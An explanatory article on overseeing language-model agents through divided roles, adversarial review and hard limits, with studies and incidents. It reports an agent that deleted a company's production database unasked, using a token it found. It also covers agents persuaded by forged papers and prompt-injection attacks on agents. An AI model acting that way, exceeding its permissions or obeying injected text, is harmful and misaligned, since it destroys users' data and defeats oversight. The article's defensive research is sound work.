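# Oversight of language-model agents: divided roles, adversarial review and hard limits

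## What are the three kinds of oversight, and what are they meant to prevent?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, placing orders or sending messages. It usually works over many steps, and a mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. Oversight means the measures people use to catch, contain or undo such mistakes. Three kinds recur in published designs: dividing the work among agents with different jobs and powers, having a second party look for faults in what an agent proposes, and setting limits in code that the model's output cannot change. An accident at a small software company in April 2026 can serve as a test case for them.

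### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent for a routine task. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes away from real customers. The next day, Crane described what happened in a post on the social network X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

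When some login details did not match, the agent tried, without being asked, to delete a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The deletion needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete data. The agent used the token to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway's servers deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds, without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live records that PocketOS's customers depend on. Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane for IBM, reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in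 staging and in production.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed to ABC News that Railway recovered the data about 30 minutes after the two men connected (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the company keeps separate off-site backups and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen.

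Crane wrote that Railway tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disagreed and listed narrower types of token, down to one limited to a single environment of a single project. He conceded that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the work required. Crane is still partly right, because the only option on Abdelwahab's list for a token that can edit domains and do nothing else is a login scheme meant for third-party apps.

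Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. Cursor's rules told the model never to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its rules. An explanation written after the event is weak evidence of what caused it, but Crane's conclusion that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing" does not depend on that explanation.

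### The agent loop and the places for a check

Agents of this kind run in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A surrounding program, the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with stated arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. One turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

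The model therefore produces only text, and text becomes action when the harness runs a tool call. A check can sit there or at several other points:

- Before the task, an operator chooses which tools, folders and credentials the agent gets, and may ask to approve a plan.
- Before an action, a gate can hold the tool call and then allow it, refuse it or pass it to a person. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent Claude Code, includes a short script that reads each shell command and refuses any that would delete a folder with everything in it.
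- During the run, software can watch the sequence of calls and results and stop the agent when some count passes a threshold.
- Afterwards, people can read the log, reverse what is reversible and change the set-up.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that checks on a whole plan come early enough to prevent any harm, but require a complete plan. Checks on single actions work when the agent plans as it goes, but cannot cover steps the model has not yet generated. Review of the finished record is useful for auditing, but comes too late to prevent harm.

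A check in the right place can still miss a harmful action. The script in Anthropic's manual would have let the PocketOS deletion through, because the script checks for a file command and the agent erased the volume with a web request to Railway.

### Divided roles, adversarial review and hard limits

Work can be divided among agents through role specialisation or separation of duties. Role specialisation gives agents different jobs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines trading systems in which analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents jointly turn market data into trades. Separation of duties means that no single party may propose, approve and carry out a sensitive action. In the PocketOS deletion, one agent did all three. Splitting it into a planner and an executor would have changed little if both ran on the same machine, since either could have opened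 the file containing the token. A rule that a second party must approve the deletion, backed by a credential the first party could not reach, would have stopped it.

In adversarial review, a second model or a person tries to find what is wrong with a proposal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer of this kind, a second model called the classifier. The agent can read files and edit inside the project unchecked, but the classifier reviews every other action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the decision.

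In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS case began similarly. The classifier's rules call for blocking such a search, so a reviewer at PocketOS would have had two chances to stop the agent, at the search and at the deletion. The deletion request identified the volume only by number, so the reviewer could not have told from it that the volume was live. It would have had to refuse because nobody had asked for a deletion, which is a sufficient reason. People can also act as reviewers, but users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many probably do so by reflex.

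A hard limit is a restriction enforced by code or infrastructure outside the model, and nothing the model writes can override it. Examples are a spending cap, a sandbox that confines what an agent can read, change or reach, and a halt that stops an agent without waiting for a model to reason. *AllPath* (2026), a study of a deployed trading agent, describes "caps the agent cannot negotiate with" and traces them to exchange and broker rules older than language models. Published trading designs mostly lack such limits. Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic schemes and found no paper that describes such a halt. None of the seven schemes with released code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

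The simplest hard limit for PocketOS would have been a token that could only edit domains. Railway chose a different limit. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice of 1 May, announced that deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours, as deletions through the dashboard already could. The new rule doesn't block any deletions, so it inconveniences honest users very little.

A halt would not have helped, since one request did all the damage. Halts are more likely to help in slower accidents. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the agent deleted the files one at a time, an automatic stop after the first few hundred would have saved nearly all of them, while a person would have had little time to read the screen and react.

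Hard limits may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the tool that runs shell commands; tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions. It can also be hard to tell a limit from a reviewer in a gate, which can use either a fixed rule or a reviewing model. The harness enforces the verdict in both cases, but only the fixed rule is a hard limit, because a reviewing model's verdict varies with what it reads.

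### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object to the loose use of the word "oversight", especially in regulation. They reserve "control" for technical and operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the fact and for policy and governance, which detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. They call control and oversight together "supervision".

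The distinction between oversight and control matters because oversight can prevent harm only through a control. An alarm for unusual behaviour is oversight, and it protects nothing unless somebody can stop the system when the alarm sounds. A token with narrow powers and a gate that refuses tool calls are controls. Most of what followed the PocketOS deletion was oversight: Crane's post, Railway's inquiry, and the record of the case as number 1469 in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. That oversight led to a control, the 48-hour delay. In everyday usage "oversight" covers both, and the three mechanisms are oversight in that broad sense.

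Manheim and Homewood say that the distinction between oversight and control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can be seen as an automated process under oversight or as a single system with a human control inside it. They leave that choice to managers, and ask them to document the method, the risk it addresses and the ways it can fail, rather than just state that there is a human in the loop.

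They also say that control requires either limits defined in advance or a person able to judge in real time. PocketOS had neither, because nobody had specified that a token for domains must not delete storage, and nine seconds was too little time for a person to judge.

### Why agents go wrong

Whether an oversight mechanism can prevent a bad action depends on the action's cause. Anthropic's account of auto mode distinguishes four causes. In an honest error, the agent wrongly assumes something about what its action will affect, for instance that a shared resource is a test copy. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal by steps the user never authorised, such as using a credential it happened to find. In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions that somebody has planted in a web page, file or tool result. The fourth cause is a model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic had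 not seen in practice when it introduced auto mode.

The PocketOS agent was both overeager and in error, and a reviewer needs different information to catch each problem. A reviewer can spot an overeager act by comparing it with the request. But if Crane had asked the agent to delete a staging volume and it had picked the wrong identification number, the deletion would have appeared to match the request. A reviewer who didn't know which Railway volume that number identified would have approved it.

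Manipulation is a different problem because an adversary chooses the text. Simon Willison, an independent software writer, distinguishes it from accidental damage and worries about it more. A low accident rate is not evidence that an agent can resist attacks, because an attacker can keep looking for cases that a check misses.

The environment can also be at fault, which Anthropic's list of causes leaves out because the environment lies outside the agent. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API would have responded the same way to an automated build script with the same token. The token was too powerful and sat in a readable file, two volumes shared a name, and the API carried out deletions immediately, while the dashboard waited two days. These flaws determined how much harm the agent's attempted deletion would do, though they didn't cause the attempt. Improving the model would not have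 fixed them.

### Harmful actions and false blocks

Two basic measures describe how well a safeguard works. The harmful-action rate, which some papers call attack success, is the share of test cases calling for refusal in which the agent carries out the harmful action. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the safeguard refuses.

A gate can reach a harmful-action rate of zero by refusing everything, which makes the agent useless, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything. Anthropic's figures for auto mode show the tradeoff between the two rates. The classifier works in two stages, a quick filter and then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions. With the second stage, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The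 overeager set has only 52 cases, so each case changes the miss rate by about two percentage points.

The practical effect of that tradeoff depends on how rare harmful actions are. If ten out of 10,000 actions were harmful, then at these rates the quick filter would let through fewer than one of them on average and interrupt legitimate work about 850 times. The full system would let through nearly two and interrupt legitimate work about 40 times. Which is better depends on how serious the harm is, for example whether the actions delete scratch files or a company's database.

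The harmful-action rate of the whole system depends on the agent's behavior as well as the gate's miss rate. If the agent attempts the harmful action in a share *a* of the test cases, and the gate misses a share *m* of attempts, the harmful-action rate is *a* × *m* when each case has a single attempt. If the agent can try again after a refusal, with up to *k* independent attempts, the rate becomes *a* × (1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*). With a miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is about 43%. This example shows how retries can raise the rate, but it is not a forecast for auto mode, because real attempts are not independent and Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds a safe alternative after a refusal.

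Experimental evidence supports this. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a test of agents handling customer transactions in which the safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review therefore favours measuring safety and success together with the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. The 5% figure comes from one study in a narrow domain, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication.

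## Does dividing an agent's work among several roles make it safer?

Published designs often mix role specialisation with separation of duties, but the two serve different purposes. Role specialisation is meant to improve performance, since an agent with a narrow job and suitable tools may do that job better than one that does everything. Separation of duties divides authority, so that one agent's mistake is not enough to cause harm.

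In experiments on competence, adding agents has improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. Dividing authority has reduced harmful actions in tests, but most of the reduction came from ordinary code and operating-system restrictions rather than from the additional agents.

### A shop with a manager

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude model run a small self-checkout shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

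Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius got a customer database, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links so that customers could pay before it ordered. Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash, a manager, set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval.

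After the manager was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

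The manager approved eight requests for each one it refused, or about 89%. If it approved harmful requests as often as harmless ones, it would have missed about 89% of the harmful ones. The true miss rate can't be calculated from the approval count, because it depends on how many of the approvals were mistakes. Anthropic attributes the manager's leniency to its running on the same underlying model as Claudius and having many of the same blind spots. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote stricter prompts.

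Written procedures helped Claudius more than adding an agent to rule on its decisions, which did not help much. Anthropic's new prompts made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, and both became more realistic. Adding Clothius, an agent with a different job, also helped, and Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear separation between its job and Claudius's.

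This evidence comes from one business, and Anthropic replaced its model, tools and prompts during the same months, while staff grew tired of haggling. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that steady weekly profits began in October 2025, but no comparison separates the effect of the manager or the procedures from that of the other changes.

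Both agents remained easy to persuade. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, and Claudius and the manager were ready to sign when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An employee also convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a large group of colleagues had voted a certain way on the manager's name. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee had become chief executive, and the people running the project had to put the manager agent back in charge.

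Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom, as Stern (2025) describes in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*. According to Futurism's *King Claudius*, a staff member persuaded Claudius that charging for goods broke company policy, and prices fell to zero. The manager agent ended the free offer. A reporter then produced forged papers in which the board suspended the manager's powers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that both agents accepted the papers. It puts the losses at more than $1,000 within three weeks, while Stern's headline gives "hundreds of dollars".

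The manager caught one serious mistake in the newsroom, so it was of some use. But its authority existed only as text that both agents read, and other text could override it. Code that rejected any price below cost would have kept working no matter which agent believed the papers. Anthropic's own shop had one restriction of this kind. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make every purchase.

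### When more agents mean more errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the controlled comparison that Project Vend could not provide. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same while the arrangement of agents changed. There were five arrangements:

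- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator agent hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate as equals until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs agents that can also message one another.

Across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using several agents instead of one lowered the success rate by 0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely. On financial analysis, the centralised arrangement raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. On Minecraft planning, the independent arrangement cut it from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%, and the other three arrangements had relative losses of between 39% and 50%.

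Records of individual runs suggest why. A financial question splits naturally into parts, so one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, may take a single agent three steps, each depending on the one before. The centralised teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

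Kim and colleagues also report how far each arrangement amplifies errors, and their most striking figure is easy to misread. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. Those numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, and they come from an analysis of the text that the agents produced during a run. They do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. For failed tasks the measure is a simple ratio,

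*A* = (1 − *P*_team) / (1 − *P*_single),

where *P* is the share of tasks completed successfully. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give similar or smaller values. A single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent teams on 37.0%, so the teams failed about 1.18 times as often. Centralised teams succeeded on 46.3%, which makes their ratio almost exactly 1. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted, the larger measure of amplification did not predict success once they had accounted for other features of the teams.

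Checking by an orchestrator reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out a fact they needed in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams had a new problem, with agents misreading one another's messages or clashing over tasks in 12% of cases. Coordination also increased the number of turns per task, from about 7 for a single agent to 28 for a centralised team and 44 for a hybrid team.

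Extra agents tended to reduce success when a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models pass 45% on more kinds of task, so if the pattern holds, fewer kinds now benefit from a team. In a small trial on web research, centralised teams that mixed different models scored 12.6 percentage points below those made up only of the stronger model.

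The best team size depends on what the designer holds fixed. Kim and colleagues found that when the total budget is fixed, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) let the total budget grow with the team and measured how much text each agent processed while building applications. Each agent processed the least in teams of about eight. This measures efficiency, and a team of eight could still make more mistakes than a team of three.

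Neither study counted harmful actions. Kim and colleagues measured whether a team finished its task, such as crafting a wall in Minecraft, and failing at that task harms nobody. Their results give reason to doubt that adding agents makes a system more reliable in general, but they don't show whether dividing authority prevents harm.

### Four roles and a single-use approval

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested that question directly, with a design that puts four roles between an agent and the computer's operating system:

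- A planner drafts actions.
- A policy gate applies fixed rules to each action, and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate treats the request as refused.
- An executor, which alone has the power to act, checks the approval again and runs the action.
- An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

Jing assumes that the agent is the attacker, or that an attacker has taken it over. The agent can write anything but cannot change the gate, the rules or the log.

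The gate accepts structured requests as well as shell commands. A shell command is free text, and people can write the same deletion in many ways, so a gate that looks for forbidden wording will miss some. A structured request names one operation from a fixed list, gives full file paths and supplies arguments of a stated type, so the gate can decide without interpreting a command.

The second detail is that each approval covers one exact version of a file and works only once. When the gate approves a file, it records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single byte. The executor computes the hash again just before running the file and stops if the two hashes differ. The executor itself also records that it has used the approval. Without these rules, an agent could get a harmless file approved and then change it, or use yesterday's approval for today's action.

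Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with an approved file or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing rule file. Jing ran them against eight versions of the system. The main results cover 117 of the disguised commands, because the other five could not have run on any computer.

| Version | Harmful commands let through (of 117) | Harmful-action rate | False blocks (of 54) |
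|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% | 0 |
| Simple gate that checks command text | 51 | 43.6% | 0 |
| Full design without a sandbox | 36 | 30.8% | 0 |
| Full design with a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 6 (11.1%) |

The simple gate made the largest difference, stopping 64 commands. The sandbox stopped another 27. The full design stopped only 15 more than the simple gate, and because it adds several features at once, it is impossible to tell which were responsible. Checking the file's hash stopped none of the 117 commands, because they do not involve swapping files, but it raised the share of tampering attempts that the system blocked from 61% to 90%. Jing warns against crediting the four roles with what the sandbox achieved.

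In calculating these rates, Jing counted an action as carried out whenever the gate asked a person to approve it, on the assumption that an unattended agent might end up approving its own request. The figures are therefore pessimistic for a system with an attentive person in it. Jing also lists a separate rate for dangerous actions that the system wrongly allowed, which was still 23.0% with everything in place. That percentage matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous commands. The scoring rule may explain part of this result, since the gate might have passed some of the 17 to a person. Even so, 7.7% is not the harmful-action rate for the whole benchmark.

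Jing also tested whether instructions alone could replace the gate. Three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, received a prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each judged 150 of the cases five times. By majority verdict, they let through 90%, 95% and 100% of 59 disguised commands. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable.

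The scoring rule also affects these numbers, because a model that obeyed the prompt and asked for approval would still count as having let the command through. GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 100%, never refused anything, but it asked first in about a third of all its calls. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt cannot replace an approval step that somebody else controls, but weaker evidence that models ignore such prompts. The comparison with the gate is also rough, because the models were tested on 59 disguised commands and the gate on 117.

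The sandbox result has a different weakness. Jing relied on a program that predicted what the sandbox would do, rather than running every case in a real one. A later test sent 94 of the commands to the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6%. That is close to the 7.7%, but none of the five commands that the program had expected to take effect was among them. Of the five that took effect, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, one gave an unreliable result, and one was a real escape, a deletion outside the workspace that the sandbox should have stopped. A test that ran 88 commands with and without the sandbox gives better evidence for it. Switching the sandbox off let through 45 commands that had been refused with it on, and no command that got through with it on was refused with it off. In the first attempt at that test, two commands reached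 the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

The gate refused none of the 54 legitimate tasks. The sandbox caused all six false blocks, which Jing attributes to folders where the gate's rules permit work but the sandbox forbids writing. Making the two consistent should remove at least some of these blocks. With so few tasks, the true rate of false blocks could be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

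Testing uncovered four defects that reviewing the design had not:

- A programming error made the system refuse two kinds of structured request every time. It looked like strictness, so the summary figures did not expose it.
- The log lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once: 10% with two writers, 22% with four and 31% with eight.
- The gate checked the request but not the file, so an agent could change the file after approval. In two of seven tests the altered file ran and deleted a decoy.
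- An approval could work more than once. The system blocked 78% of attempts at reuse before Jing fixed this, and all of them afterwards.

The lost log entries matter because the auditor works only from the log. A lock that makes programs take turns stopped the losses, though each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The software also skipped damaged entries without warning until Jing added a check that counts them. The system also slows down as the log grows. Finding the oldest approval took two thirds of a second at 50,000 entries, which a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach within a month or two. A redesign cut that time to about a quarter of a second.

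Jing designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran the tests alone, on a single Windows computer. Another team might write disguised commands that Jing did not think of, which could raise the harmful-action rate.

### One component reads, another acts

Jing's executor has powers that the planner lacks. Security engineers call this privilege separation, and they used it long before language models existed. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, gives the example of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its developers split it into two parts so that an attacker who takes over the part that handles connections from unknown users does not gain the powers of the other.

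Fokou applies the same split to agents. One process reasons but cannot execute anything, a second executes without reasoning, and a validator sits between them. To test the design, Fokou skipped the model and sent harmful tool calls straight to the validator, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The validator blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false blocks, and its strictest setting blocked all 280. Fokou and Jing each tested their own system on a different set of attacks, so their results cannot be used to rank the two designs.

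Another split is meant to defend against prompt injection. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that training alone can never guarantee that a model will tell instructions from data. The model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, and nothing in it proves where each part came from. An attacker can imitate whatever features the model has learned to trust. Their theorem shows only that some attack has a nonzero chance of succeeding, which might be tiny.

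If a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, a designer can keep the data away from the model that acts. One component reads the untrusted text but cannot take actions, and a second component takes the actions without ever seeing the text. Willison described a two-model version of this design in 2023. The design is difficult to use because the acting component often needs to know something about the text's contents.

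In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how much dividing the roles reduces an agent's usefulness on long programming tasks. An agent had to fix 232 real software bugs, and each bug report contained a planted instruction to create or delete a file. The undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out the planted instruction in 97.0% of cases. With a strict split, in which nothing passes from the reader to the actor, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs because the actor had no description of the fault it had to repair. This shows why a strict split suits tasks that an agent can plan in advance better than tasks where each step depends on what it has just read.

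Their solution is to let the reader send the actor short hints. The reader sees the bug report and everything the actor has done so far, so it can suggest only the next useful fact. Software cuts off or blocks any hint longer than 100 characters, and a second model screens each hint for planted instructions. With this setup, the agents fixed 62.5% of the bugs and carried out none of the planted instructions, at about twice the cost of the undefended agent.

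Hu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own system. It took full control of the reader every time, and the actor carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%. When they ran those 11 cases five more times each, the attack never worked. They attribute the successes to chance variation in the model's output, which means an attacker who can keep trying will sometimes succeed. Longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack.

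The results varied more on other kinds of task. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, the twin agents completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent, and reduced the harmful-action rate from 41.5% to 0.1%. CaMeL, an earlier design that mostly fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, allowed no harmful actions but completed only 30.9% of tasks. Hu and colleagues gave it fewer retries than its designers had, which lowered its score by about four points. On AgentDojo's tasks in the messaging program Slack, though, the twin agents completed only 66.7%, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. The programming test also treats only the bug report as hostile. The acting agent reads the program's files and the output of its own commands, so an instruction planted in either would reach it directly.

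A designer can make the channel between reader and actor much narrower than a 100-character hint. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built at Amazon in which a reader with no powers looks at a web page and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Software turns any other answer into "unclear". A hostile page can then pass on at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, per question. A 100-character hint can carry about 650 bits if each character may be any of the 95 on an ordinary keyboard. The narrow channel prevents the page from giving the actor orders, but the page can still cause a wrong answer, and an actor that relies on a wrong "no" may do harm.

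The same reasoning works in the other direction, to keep private data from leaking. Eisenach and colleagues consider one agent that can read a company's source code but has no network access, and another that can search the web but cannot see the code. The two exchange only mail. Let *S* be the private code, *M* all the mail the first agent sends, *E* everything the second agent sends to the outside world, and *Z* the information that is public anyway. If the code can influence *E* only through the mail, and the mail has a fixed total length of *k* bytes, then

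*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

Here *I* is the amount of information that one thing gives about another, and *H* is the most information that the mail can contain. The first step holds because processing the mail cannot give the second agent more information about the code than the mail contains. A 200-byte question can therefore leak at most 1,600 bits. The bound fails if the agents have any other channel, such as a shared file or the timing of their messages. L3M also does not yet enforce a limit on the length of the mail.

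Restricting an agent's powers also makes it less capable when nobody is attacking. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents 37 command-line tasks with three attempts at each. With a shell and no review, their system solved 41.7% of the tasks. Without a shell, and with only tools whose effects it could undo or limit in advance, it solved 27.0%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the same model with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. Eisenach and colleagues say that they had not yet tuned their system, so the gap between its two scores is a better estimate of the restriction's effect than the gap between its restricted score and Claude Code's.

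### Can agents approve one another's requests?

Separation of duties comes from offices, where it forces an employee who wants to cheat to find a colleague willing to take part. Jing cites an analysis in which the company Kovrr argues that this protection disappears among agents, because they can get their own requests approved "by routing through each other". If every approver is an agent that tends to agree, requiring a second approval adds little protection.

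Project Vend supports the objection. The manager agent approved nearly all of Claudius's requests. Both agents were built from the same model and inclined to please the same customers, which was enough to produce this pattern without collusion, and nothing suggests that they colluded.

Jing's benchmark partly tests the objection because its scoring counts every request for approval as granted. The 7.7% is therefore the result with an approver that never refuses. The remaining protection comes from the gate's outright refusals and from the sandbox, and an agreeable second agent would weaken neither. But Jing excluded agents that work together from the study. Two agents with different powers might each take a permitted step and together cause harm, for instance if one is allowed to read private files and the other to send email.

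In L3M, an agent can pass powers to the agents it creates but never to itself, and it cannot pass on more than it has. Eisenach and colleagues proved these rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An agent therefore gains no new powers by creating a helper and asking it for permission. The proofs do not cover powers that a person grants later, so an agent could still try to persuade its user to grant it more.

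When L3M cannot undo or confine an action, the agent proposing it discusses it with a reviewer that has no tools, and a person decides if the two cannot agree. In the experiment on command-line tasks, the reviewer and the agent eventually agreed that about 90% of shell commands were safe. About 6% of the reviewed commands led to a safer alternative, the agent withdrew 2%, and 2.4% ended in a stalemate that a person would have had to settle. Review did not measurably change how many tasks the agents solved, but it increased the number of model calls by about 85%. The tasks contained no attacks, so the experiment could not show how often the reviewer would stop a harmful command.

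A gate made of fixed rules avoids the problem of agreeable approvers. Bhattarai and Vu prove that nothing a model writes can make such a gate run an action its rules forbid, provided that every action passes through the gate and the code is correct. Jing's four defects show that correct code is hard to achieve even in a program of 1,635 lines. Bhattarai and Vu also note that the guarantee covers only forbidden actions, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. In Anthropic's shop, a fixed rule could have capped the refunds, but deciding which customers deserved a refund would still have taken judgement.

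## When does a second model catch the first one's mistakes, and when does it add its own?

When no fixed rule can settle a question, such as which customers deserve a refund, designers often ask a second model to judge. The simplest reviewer is a critic, which reads a proposal or watches an agent at work and points out what looks wrong. A judge with a checklist goes through the requirements one at a time to decide whether the work is good enough. In a debate, two models argue over an answer in front of a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model. Some designs let a reviewer object only if it cites evidence that others can check, such as a log entry or a limit that the proposal breaks. Review can happen before an agent goes live, as in the development of AllPath, or action by action, as with Claude Code's classifier.

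A reviewer that catches mistakes will sometimes also flag work that was fine. If the agent then changes that work, or the reviewer replaces it, the review has added a mistake.

### When review does net harm

Suppose that a share *e* of an agent's proposals is wrong. A reviewer repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. The share of right outcomes then changes by

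Δ = *r*·*e* − *b*·(1 − *e*).

Review helps only when *r*·*e* > *b*·(1 − *e*), or equivalently, when *e* > *b*/(*r* + *b*).

A reviewer that repairs 40% of an agent's wrong proposals and spoils 5% of its right ones will lower the success rate if the agent is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer repairs 40 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so the success rate falls from 90% to 89.5%. It falls even though the reviewer is eight times as likely to repair a wrong proposal as to spoil a right one. The reviewer would break even if it spoiled 4.4% of right proposals, or if the agent were wrong 11.1% of the time. A more accurate agent needs a reviewer that spoils a smaller share of right proposals. If the agent were wrong only 2% of the time, a reviewer with the same repair rate would lower the success rate if it spoiled more than about 0.8% of them.

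The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If an uncaught error is *c* times as bad as a spoiled proposal, the condition becomes *c*·*r*·*e* > *b*·(1 − *e*). With *c* = 10, the reviewer in the example is well worth having. A model that would do harm by editing routine code could still be useful for checking deletions, where an uncaught error is much worse.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) published this condition in different notation in *The Intervention Paradox* and tested it. They trained a small critic to predict, partway through a task, whether an agent was going to fail. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

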